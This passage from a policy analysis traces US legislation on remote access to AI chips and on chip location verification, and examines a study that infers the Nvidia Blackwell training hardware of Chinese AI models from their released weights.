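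Checks of this kind also take away some of customers' privacy. The Senate bill would require a public report within a year on how to protect privacy and limit compliance costs, while the House text has no such provision. American law also generally prohibits providers from giving customers' records to the government. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a separate bill to let providers report suspicious use, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. The bill would reduce providers' legal risk by weakening protections for their customers.

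Even people who wanted a bill worried that the House text was too broad. It covers software that customers use online as well as rented chips, so BIS could in principle require licenses for access to an ordinary business program or an American AI model. IAPS considered this a current issue in 2026, after the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a license to export two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models, but according to IAPS it was unclear whether existing law let the government control their use over a network. The House bill would probably give the government that power.

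Baker McKenzie partly answered this concern by arguing that the required finding of serious risk suggests that not every online service would be affected. But the "could pose" standard is easy to meet. The narrower Senate bill, S. 3519, addresses the concern more convincingly.

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
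| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies with a parent there |
| Services | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure such as servers, processors and storage |
| User's location | Anywhere other than the item's location | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Required finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
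| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Commerce Control List is BIS's list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and it includes advanced AI chips. Most everyday products are subject to the EAR but are not on the list.

IAPS thought the Senate bill, by contrast, was too narrow. It would cover a customer who rents a bare server and installs its own software, but not one who trains the same model through a managed platform, where the provider runs the underlying machines. IAPS recommended adding such platforms to the definition. In 2024, the software trade group BSA had asked the Commerce Department to do the opposite and explicitly exclude platforms from the identity rule. IAPS has the better argument if the goal is to control AI training, because customers could easily avoid a definition that depends on who installs the software. The Senate bill's requirement of a demonstrated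 risk might also be hard to meet, because BIS would need evidence of harmful use and cannot easily see what customers run.

BIS's limited capacity is another problem. ITI (2025), a letter from a trade association of 80 technology companies, urged Congress to make sure that BIS could enforce existing controls before changing them. The House bill authorises no new money. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024) put the cost of the earlier bill at about $8 million through 2029. At $200,000 per employee per year, that would pay for around eight people over five years. They could handle licenses for a few dozen large clusters, but not for cloud customers in general. Limited capacity is therefore a much stronger objection to broad regulations than to giving BIS the power to write narrow ones. ITI also supported a $122 million increase in BIS's budget, which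 would cover the estimated cost many times over.

ITI was also concerned that restricting American cloud computing could push foreign countries toward Chinese chips and models. This is hardly an objection in the case of the Chinese developers in the news reports, since the aim is to deny them American chips, although Huawei would gain business. The greater risk is that customers in other countries might switch because they fear Washington would one day cut them off. The House text gives them some reason to worry because it covers all foreigners, while the Senate bill largely removes the problem. ITI acknowledged that an early version of the Senate text was an improvement but still asked for more precision.

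BSA had raised a related concern about the 2024 identity rule, that American providers would lose business to European and Asian rivals not subject to similar requirements. This criticism applies less to the remote-access bill because its authority depends on the item rather than the provider's nationality. A Malaysian neocloud with Nvidia chips would come under the same rules as Microsoft. Enforcing them in Malaysia would be harder, but BIS could threaten to block the neocloud's next shipment of chips.

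### In the Senate Banking Committee

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which is responsible for export controls and already had the McCormick-Wyden version. Lawyers and commentators agreed that the bill was not politically important enough to get its own floor time in the Senate. Baker McKenzie thought the strong bipartisan vote might allow the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Chemical Facility Security News considered that unlikely and expected the bill to become law only as part of legislation that Congress had to pass.

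The sponsors had already tried the defense bill in September 2025, when Lawler proposed his text for the House version and McCormick and Wyden offered theirs as an amendment to the Senate version. Neither attempt seems to have succeeded. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025), Tim Scott highlighted measures on land purchases near military bases and investment in China among his committee's main achievements in the final bill. Ten days later, McCormick and Wyden introduced a separate bill on remote access.

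It isn't clear why the committee then left both bills waiting. Opposition from BIS is an unlikely reason, since the agency had argued for the power. The committee did have to choose between two quite different texts, and technology companies were asking for further changes even to the narrower one. In June 2026, Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* offered the House text again for the next defense bill. In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill as waiting in the Banking Committee.

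In November BIS issued its own rule on rented computing power, which made the bill less urgent, but Congress could still use the bill to settle the doubt about whether BIS had the authority to regulate rentals at all. As of early December 2026, the Remote Access Security Act had not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it, alone or inside another bill, before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire as its predecessor did two years earlier.

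## March to July 2026: location checks advance in Congress

While the Remote Access Security Act remained in the Senate Banking Committee, the Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggled chips, moved ahead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, and in July senators prepared to add it to the annual defense bill. The bill is best known for requiring location checks on AI chips, but by then its sponsors had loosened it enough that an exporter might comply with inspections or signed statements.

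### How a chip proves where it is

To verify a chip's location, the exporter, or someone it trusts, runs a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns the signature. Only that chip has the key, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new. The server measures how long the reply takes, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs can already prove their identity in this way. Demonstrations have worked with H100s.

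Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because indirect cables, busy routers and signing the reply all take time. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows.

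An exporter might register a chip in Johor and run a landmark server in Singapore, about 25 kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds could come from Johor, Kuala Lumpur or part of Sumatra, which is usually precise enough for export controls because it rules out China. Even the southern island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore.

If smugglers took the chip to Inner Mongolia, where a US official placed DeepSeek's alleged Blackwells, it would be about 4,400 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply over fiber would take at least 44 milliseconds. Radio and satellite links can be faster, because light travels about 50% faster through air or space than through glass, but the round trip would still take 29 milliseconds.

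One slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, because a congested line in Johor could also cause it. If a chip that used to reply in 5 milliseconds now always takes at least 44, the exporter has good reason to investigate. A reply to a server in Seoul within 20 milliseconds would show that the chip had left Johor, because it would put the chip within 2,000 kilometres of Seoul, and Johor is more than 4,600 kilometres away.

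The method works less well close to China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. An exporter might have to put a landmark server inside the customer's data center or send an inspector.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Joseph Hoefer objected that people can route location pings through proxy networks or disable them "with relative ease." A proxy can defeat a system that looks up a computer's internet address, but it can't make a distant chip appear nearby in a timed and signed check, because it doesn't have the chip's key and relaying the message only adds delay. To get around that, a smuggler would have to extract the key and leave a copy near the landmark server, which would mean breaking into each chip if every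 chip has its own key.

Disabling the check is much easier, because anyone who has the chip can disconnect it from the internet, and the lack of a response won't show where the chip went. Some lawful data centers also operate without an outside connection, so their chips wouldn't respond either.

The check also cannot identify a remote user. Hoefer gave the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. American trade associations made a similar argument against the bill in July 2025, using the story of the engineers with suitcases of hard drives.

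### Nvidia's software and Beijing's complaint

By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location software but had not released it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). Data center operators could choose to install the software, which would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It would also use the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and let a chip prove its identity. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was looking into support for Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

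Nvidia described the software as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. The company later confirmed to Reuters that the product, called Fleet Intelligence, could identify the country a chip was in, but Nvidia would not say whether the product would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

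Because the tool was optional, it wouldn't have helped much. An honest operator could use it to notice a theft, but the shell companies in the DeepSeek story allegedly planned to move the servers from the start and would have had no reason to install it. Almost a year later, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

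China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia over whether such features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for Americans to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia firmly denied it. Security specialists cited by TRT World thought location checks could work without compromising a chip or its user's confidential data. Signing a random number does not in itself let the server read files or send the chip commands. But Nvidia's product also collects information about the chips' condition, so customers have to trust more software than signing alone would require.

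The original version of the Chip Security Act also gave the regulator's suspicion some basis. Besides location checks, it would have required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Such a method could well let an American company remotely disable a chip in China. The sponsors soon removed this provision. A July 2025 draft states that nothing in the bill directs the department to require a "kill switch", but it does not forbid one.

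### From location checks to several accepted methods

According to the US House of Representatives record, Huizenga introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, and six others. Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version the same month. In *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, published by Huizenga's office, the House sponsors said they were responding to reports of smuggling and pointed to the select committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek. The Wall Street Journal's hard-drive story came out four weeks after the House bill was introduced.

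The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before anyone exported it, sent it on to another country or transferred it within a foreign country. The department could have chosen the verification technique.

The committee approved a considerably different version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes much of that version and compares its deadlines with the original ones. In June, Huizenga offered another revision as an amendment to the House defense bill.

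| | Original, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably verifies whether a chip has illegally gone to a destination of concern | The same, as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Site audits, attestations, location checks or other methods | The same, and the department may vary them by region and company |
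| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | When a license holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | When the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip was not diverted | The department may require such reports |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

An attestation is a signed statement that all the chips are accounted for. Under Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, it generally has to come from a company headquartered in the United States, or a subsidiary of one, that has kept the chips under continuous and secure control. This suits large American cloud companies such as Microsoft, which could attest to the chips in a Malaysian data center it runs instead of having each chip reply to a landmark server. The attestation could be true even if Microsoft rented all the chips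 to a Chinese developer.

The on-site audits are a weaker substitute. Rehman, who has no legal training and describes the post as a quick reading of the bill, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so a data center could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, make some visits at short notice. The smugglers in the DeepSeek story reportedly waited until an inspection was over. The committee version requires "reliable verification", so the Commerce Department could still decide in its regulations that announced audits are not reliable enough.

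The committee strengthened the bill in one respect, the reporting duty. The original duty applied to companies that had received "a license or other authorization", but exporters generally needed no license to sell to a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia, so a supplier could have argued that it didn't have to report those chips missing. The committee version has BIS require reports whenever a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of the forbidden countries, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. That could cover chips that stop responding, which is the most likely sign of smuggling. The June amendment weakened the duty again by letting the department decide whether to require such reports.

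None of the three versions would automatically cover chips already abroad. A server that reached Johor in 2025 could stay there for its whole working life without a location check, unless its owner sent it to another country or transferred it to someone else in Malaysia.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, extended the deadlines. The timing is inconclusive. The one-year deadline and the audits were already in the July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act*, eight months before the committee's vote and before most of the public lobbying. Huizenga acknowledged "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration, so companies had some influence. But either companies or the administration could have asked for more time.

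If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

The same July 2025 draft also moved the bill further from addressing rented chips. In the original bill, one purpose of the later, stronger mechanisms was to detect "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", and the department had to study "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing. Such checks might have revealed a large training run on a rented cluster, but they wouldn't have identified the customer, and before November 2026 the industry didn't regard such use as unauthorized anyway. The draft replaced this purpose with detecting "diversion" and cut workload verification. It came a month after the hard-drive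 story, which one might have expected to push the sponsors in the opposite direction. Under the June 2026 amendment, the department would study ways to verify whether someone had illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip, which restores a little of the original wording.

### The committee vote of 26 March 2026

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, but *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, reported a vote of 42 to 0. A copy of the official record on Congress Docket also gives 42 to 0 "by the Yeas and Nays", meaning the clerk recorded each member's vote. The record is the better source, but both accounts could be true if the committee first approved the bill by voice and recorded the votes later, which often happens when a chairman postpones a roll call.

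The previous week, US prosecutors had charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. The accused allegedly used a shell company and fooled auditors with relabelled dummy servers.

Bloomberg Government linked the bill's new urgency to this indictment. Huizenga's office also cited the indictment and the November 2025 charges over chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia. The select committee again cited its DeepSeek report, according to Asianet Newsable. The statements in Huizenga's release and in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) don't mention Chinese companies that train models on chips abroad.

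Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, talked about espionage, theft and diversion, and wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Moolenaar claimed that the bill would deny adversaries "access to computing power", which overstates its effect. The bill might keep a particular chip out of China, but Tencent could keep using the same kind of chip in Osaka.

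Six days earlier, the sponsors had used similar examples in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, which Tom Cotton's office published as *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026). Besides Super Micro and DeepSeek, they listed a ring that removed Nvidia's labels before shipping chips to China, a network that used Malaysia and Thailand, the fraud charges in Singapore, and an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Only Megaspeed was mainly a cloud computing business, and Cotton and Huizenga's concern there was also where the hardware had gone. They didn't mention INF Tech, Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent.

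The Super Micro case supported the bill's original text. A dummy server has no working Nvidia chip, so it can't sign a landmark server's random number, regardless of its label. But the version before the committee also accepted on-site audits, which the accused had allegedly defeated. An auditor who connected to every server and requested signatures from its chips would have caught the dummies, but the definition of an audit doesn't require this.

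### Industry objections and the tracking companies' reply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD among others, had come out against the bill at the start of the month. Its president, John Neuffer, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) and warned that costly and unproven security features could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

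The committee's version partly addressed this objection, because audits and attestations need no new mechanism on the chip. Huizenga's June amendment went further, stating that the law would not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware. NBC News reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that the association was still strongly opposed in June.

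Hoefer called real-time tracking of chips infeasible at scale. But timed replies don't need to be continuous, and the messages are small. If ten million chips replied once a day, the landmark servers would receive about 116 replies a second, which is not much for an ordinary web service. It would probably be harder to keep track of repairs, resales and broken connections, and to decide what to do when thousands of chips belonging to compliant owners fail to reply on a given day.

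Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigned for the bill, called this a Catch-22 because companies could refuse to deploy the technology and then cite the lack of deployment against it. That criticism is fair for worldwide use, but Congress could have asked first for a trial in a few large data centers, including some where testers tried to cheat. Under a milder version of this idea in the June amendment, the Commerce Department would first assess the methods and their costs and report to Congress within 210 days.

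Security is a more serious concern, because any software that answers location checks for a chip gives hackers another possible target. Hoefer warned that location features could expose chips to manipulation and create a map of sensitive sites. A hacker who stole the landmark servers' records could learn roughly where many chips were. This risk would be smaller if the servers kept only the result of each check (near enough or not) and deleted the measured distance, but the bill doesn't require this.

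On 18 June 2026, six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology wrote to support the bill, arguing that it would make American chip companies more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The reasoning is that Washington would allow more exports if it knew where the chips went, and the original bill raised the possibility of looser controls for countries whose chips have such safeguards. One of the six, GeoComply, called better location verification a straightforward win for American security and industry. These companies stood to gain customers from the bill, but the chipmakers also had a financial interest. The Center for AI Safety quoted David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

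Foster later made the strongest challenge to Neuffer's claim that the technology might be infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in private technical discussions that of course they could do it, Infobae reported in November 2026. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so his is the only account of the discussions. It is believable, however, because Nvidia had already built software that estimates a chip's location from network delays. According to the same Infobae report, CSET concluded in September 2026 that timed signals were the cheapest of the available methods.

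Official cost estimates don't show how much chipmakers would pay. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more BIS employees. It expected the private costs it counted to stay below $214 million a year. But it counted only what companies that don't need a license would spend supplying information when BIS asks for it. It left out the cost of the security mechanisms where they become license conditions, because budget law does not treat such conditions as a mandate.

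### The Senate defense bill

In August 2025, Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the bill to that year's defense legislation, and he tried the same route again with his June 2026 amendment. This time the Senate also took it up. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by Jim Banks's office, reported on 15 July that the Chip Security Act would be part of the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill, the package of changes that a bill's leaders put together before a vote. The package was also to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

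According to the item, this was a sign of broad support among senior senators, even though the technology industry opposed all three bills. The administration had not taken a public position on any of them. But its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips, according to Transformer, and both Huizenga and Moolenaar cited that plan when they promoted the bill. Republicans could therefore support location checks as part of the president's own policy, which was less clearly true of the remote-access bill.

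The defense bill was in difficulty that week because Senate Democrats had voted against starting debate on it, over its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. By November the Senate version included the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared the act for the final defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senators did not include the Remote Access Security Act among the three bills they chose in July, although the House had passed it in January.

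## 2026: named developers, model weights and trade figures

While Congress worked on location checks, reporters and officials identified Chinese developers using Nvidia's newest chips and gave figures for that use. The largest figure was for ByteDance. The Wall Street Journal reported on about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for the company's use, costing more than $2.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta was less than a tenth of that size.

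If the chips are B200s, their aggregate TPP is about 1.3 billion. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated Malaysia 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, not counting chips at operators that BIS had approved. At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in under four days and one of 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model, in about five weeks.

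ByteDance's cluster doesn't stand out much in Malaysia. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster would take up about a tenth of that half. Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their end users, so the government may know little more about these customers than what newspapers have reported.

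Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch in the summer that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies the chips at home if "you just go over to Malaysia, you can do whatever you want" (Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*). His argument supports a remote-access rule.

### The accusation against Moonshot AI

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models, "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to Tom's Hardware. The GB300 is one of the strongest Blackwell chips. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using information extracted from Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3, which it had just released, according to Barik in The Indian Express.

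Kratsios made two allegations in that sentence, with different legal consequences. Under the headquarters rule, Moonshot needed a license to buy GB300 servers anywhere, but Tom's Hardware called renting them "apparently fair game". Under BIS's later majority-user interpretation, the Thai arrangement might also have needed a license.

The words Tom's Hardware quotes give no location for the acquired servers. If they were in China, somebody had smuggled them in. A Moonshot subsidiary might instead have bought them illegally for a site in Thailand, where a location check would have found nothing wrong. "Acquired" might also loosely describe servers that a middleman bought on Moonshot's behalf.

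Kratsios relied on American intelligence, according to Fernholz, and published no evidence. Moonshot needed more computing power that month. It recommended at least 64 H20 chips just to run K3, and demand for the model was so high that the company ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. CNBC reported that Moonshot had also made inquiries at European data centers. Those inquiries suggest that it was looking for chips to rent abroad, though they don't show that it signed a contract.

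### How a chip leaves a trace in a model

Until November 2026, almost everything known about these developers' chips came from unnamed sources, officials and a few company documents. On 12 November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small research group called Unemployment Labs, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Its evidence comes only from model weights that the developers had released to the public.

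Before training begins, software fills a new model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. These numbers are not truly random, because a formula produces them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the framework that most developers use, generates them on a GPU with a formula called Philox, as *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) confirms.

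Philox suits GPUs because it can calculate any number in its sequence directly from the seed and a counter, without first producing the earlier ones. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026) describes this as very practical for work that many processors share. A GPU's threads run side by side, and each can produce its own part of the sequence without waiting for the others.

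The threads take turns writing their numbers into the model, so each number's position depends on how many threads there are. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81.

A real GPU has far more threads. Nvidia builds its chips from processing units called streaming multiprocessors, and on both Hopper and Blackwell each unit runs up to 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The number of units differs between the generations:

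| Chips | Processing units | Threads | Positions the first thread fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | 1; 270,337; 540,673 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | 1; 303,105; 606,209 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | 1; 311,297; 622,593 |

Anyone who knows the seed and finds enough of the original numbers can therefore tell which layout produced them. Chips with the same number of units leave the same trace, so the method can't distinguish a B200 from a B300, or an H100 from an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia could once sell to China.

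Months of training change most of a model's starting numbers, though many keep a faint statistical resemblance to their old values. A language model also stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, including tokens reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data. As a result, some of the rows for those reserved tokens keep their exact starting values.

DePue didn't know the seeds, so he tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout and measured how well each one matched the published weights. Some of these would match fairly well by luck. He estimated with a statistical model that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, which is roughly what one would expect from six trillion independent tries. The best real match for each of the six models he identified was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, too high for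 coincidence to be a serious explanation. He then checked the settings he had found on other weights he had kept out of the search.

### Six models from four companies

All six models came out in April 2026 or later. Their developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax (an AI company in Shanghai) and Ant Group (the payments company affiliated with Alibaba).

| Developer | Model | Chips that fit the trace | Physical chip that reproduced it |
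|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | Not tested |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | GB200 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | Not tested |
| MiniMax | M3 | B200 or B300 | Not tested |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | Not tested |

The tests on physical chips are the most convincing part of the study. DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the other 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. An H100 could not reproduce these rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving numbers and the B300 failed. Changing the seed by one also destroyed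 the match.

DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, which probably means it kept using the same in-house code while moving from one chip generation to the next. The shared seed also makes it less likely that an outside contractor generated V4-Flash's starting weights on hardware DeepSeek never used.

The evidence for Kimi K3 is thinner but still strong, because a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows. It is also consistent with Kratsios's July allegation, which named the GB300. K3's trace fits the GB200 and GB300 but not the B200 and B300. Financial Express reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that fits the B200 or B300. If both readings are right, Moonshot had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system, though Kratsios mentioned only one.

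DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware, and it was right every time. On their own, 24 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. A larger sample would have been hard to find because few developers disclose their training hardware, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. The exact matches on physical chips are better evidence than the 24 disclosures.

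DePue found only one other kind of hardware that could leave the same trace, AMD's MI300X. It has 304 processing units, and an operator can switch off all but 148 or 152 of them. When DePue did this on an MI300X, he reproduced the layout. But AMD chips produce slightly different numbers, which let him rule them out for V4-Flash. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models. It's also hard to think of an innocent reason to switch off half of an expensive chip. An AMD explanation would not clear the developers, because the United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

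DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the work, but he doesn't name them. His code is public, but Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, said that two days after publication the public files did not include data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from any of the four companies.

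### Developers without a Blackwell trace

The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still had Hopper traces. This is surprising in Tencent's case, since it had reportedly been using B200s in Osaka since the summer of 2025. Tencent could have used the B200s to run finished models or to train ones it hasn't published. Developers also often build later versions on an old model, so Tencent may have created the starting weights before it had the new chips. Alibaba's Hopper trace is easier to reconcile with the earlier reports, which had said only that it used high-end Nvidia products in Southeast Asia.

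ByteDance has the largest reported Blackwell cluster, but it is missing from the study because it keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private, so the method can't examine them. A count of Blackwell traces is therefore a poor guide to which Chinese developers use the most Blackwell chips.

The method may also become less useful now that DePue has published it. A developer could generate the starting weights on an old Hopper chip and move them to a Blackwell cluster for training, or overwrite the unused rows before release. The weaker traces in the other weights would be harder to remove. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported an official's February prediction that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips. DeepSeek either didn't try or didn't know about these rows.

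### The estimate of 12,000 chips

From the six models, DePue estimated that the developers had used about 12,000 Blackwell GPUs in five training runs, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. Kimi K3 accounts for about 4,500 of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for about 3,000. This part of the study is much weaker than the rest, because nothing in the weights reveals how many chips there were. DePue had to work it out from the size of each model:

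number of chips = operations needed ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training)

The number of operations needed for training depends on the amount of training data, which the published weights don't reveal either. For Kimi K3 and V4-Pro, the study assumes that training took two to three months. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 4,500 chips, each about as fast as a B200, would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 75 days. If Moonshot achieved only 20 percent, it would have needed 9,000 chips to do the same work in that time. If it used faster 8-bit arithmetic, it could have used far fewer than 4,500. Small changes in the assumptions easily produce a threefold range of estimates, and The Vanguard reports that the researchers are not confident in those assumptions.

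The estimate also assumes that the chips that created the starting weights did the training. This is probably true, because creating the starting weights is normally the first step of the training job and is simplest to do on the cluster that will do the rest. But this step takes little computing power, so a company with one Blackwell server and thousands of Hopper chips could have started a model on the Blackwell server and trained it on the Hopper chips. According to the study, the trace "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Some of the coverage was less careful. Financial Express, for example, wrote that the models "were trained" on Blackwell GPUs.

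DePue estimated the cost of the chips at roughly $70,000 per GPU, a price he took from the Wall Street Journal's figures for ByteDance. That gives about $315 million for Kimi K3's chips and $210 million for V4-Pro's. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for the racks that INF Tech used. At that price, both totals would be more than a third lower. The ByteDance figure may include more than the servers.

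The estimate for V4-Pro is consistent with the several thousand Blackwells that The Information reported for DeepSeek in December 2025, but the type of chip fits that report less well. The smugglers in the report preferred eight-chip servers, which can hold B200s or B300s, while GB200s and GB300s usually come in larger racks. V4-Flash therefore fits the report better than V4-Pro does. DeepSeek might have had a second source of chips for V4-Pro, perhaps a rented one, or its suppliers might have learned to move whole racks.

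### Why the weights don't favour either remedy

A GB300 has 152 processing units wherever it is, so K3's starting weights would contain the same numbers whether Moonshot created them on smuggled servers in China or rented servers in Thailand. The study acknowledges that it can't determine where the chips were, how the developers got access to them, or whether anyone broke export law. It notes that nobody has reported an export license for these chips to any of the four companies, but a license would have mattered only if a company had bought the chips or someone had brought them into China.

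The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the controls are failing than for any particular fix. Fernholz notes that the controls are ostensibly meant to stop Chinese developers from training on the most powerful chips, and by that standard it hardly matters where the chips are. But the choice between location checks and an access rule depends on their location. If DeepSeek rented the chips for V4-Pro, even those 3,000 would be about nine times the threshold BIS adopted a week after the study came out.

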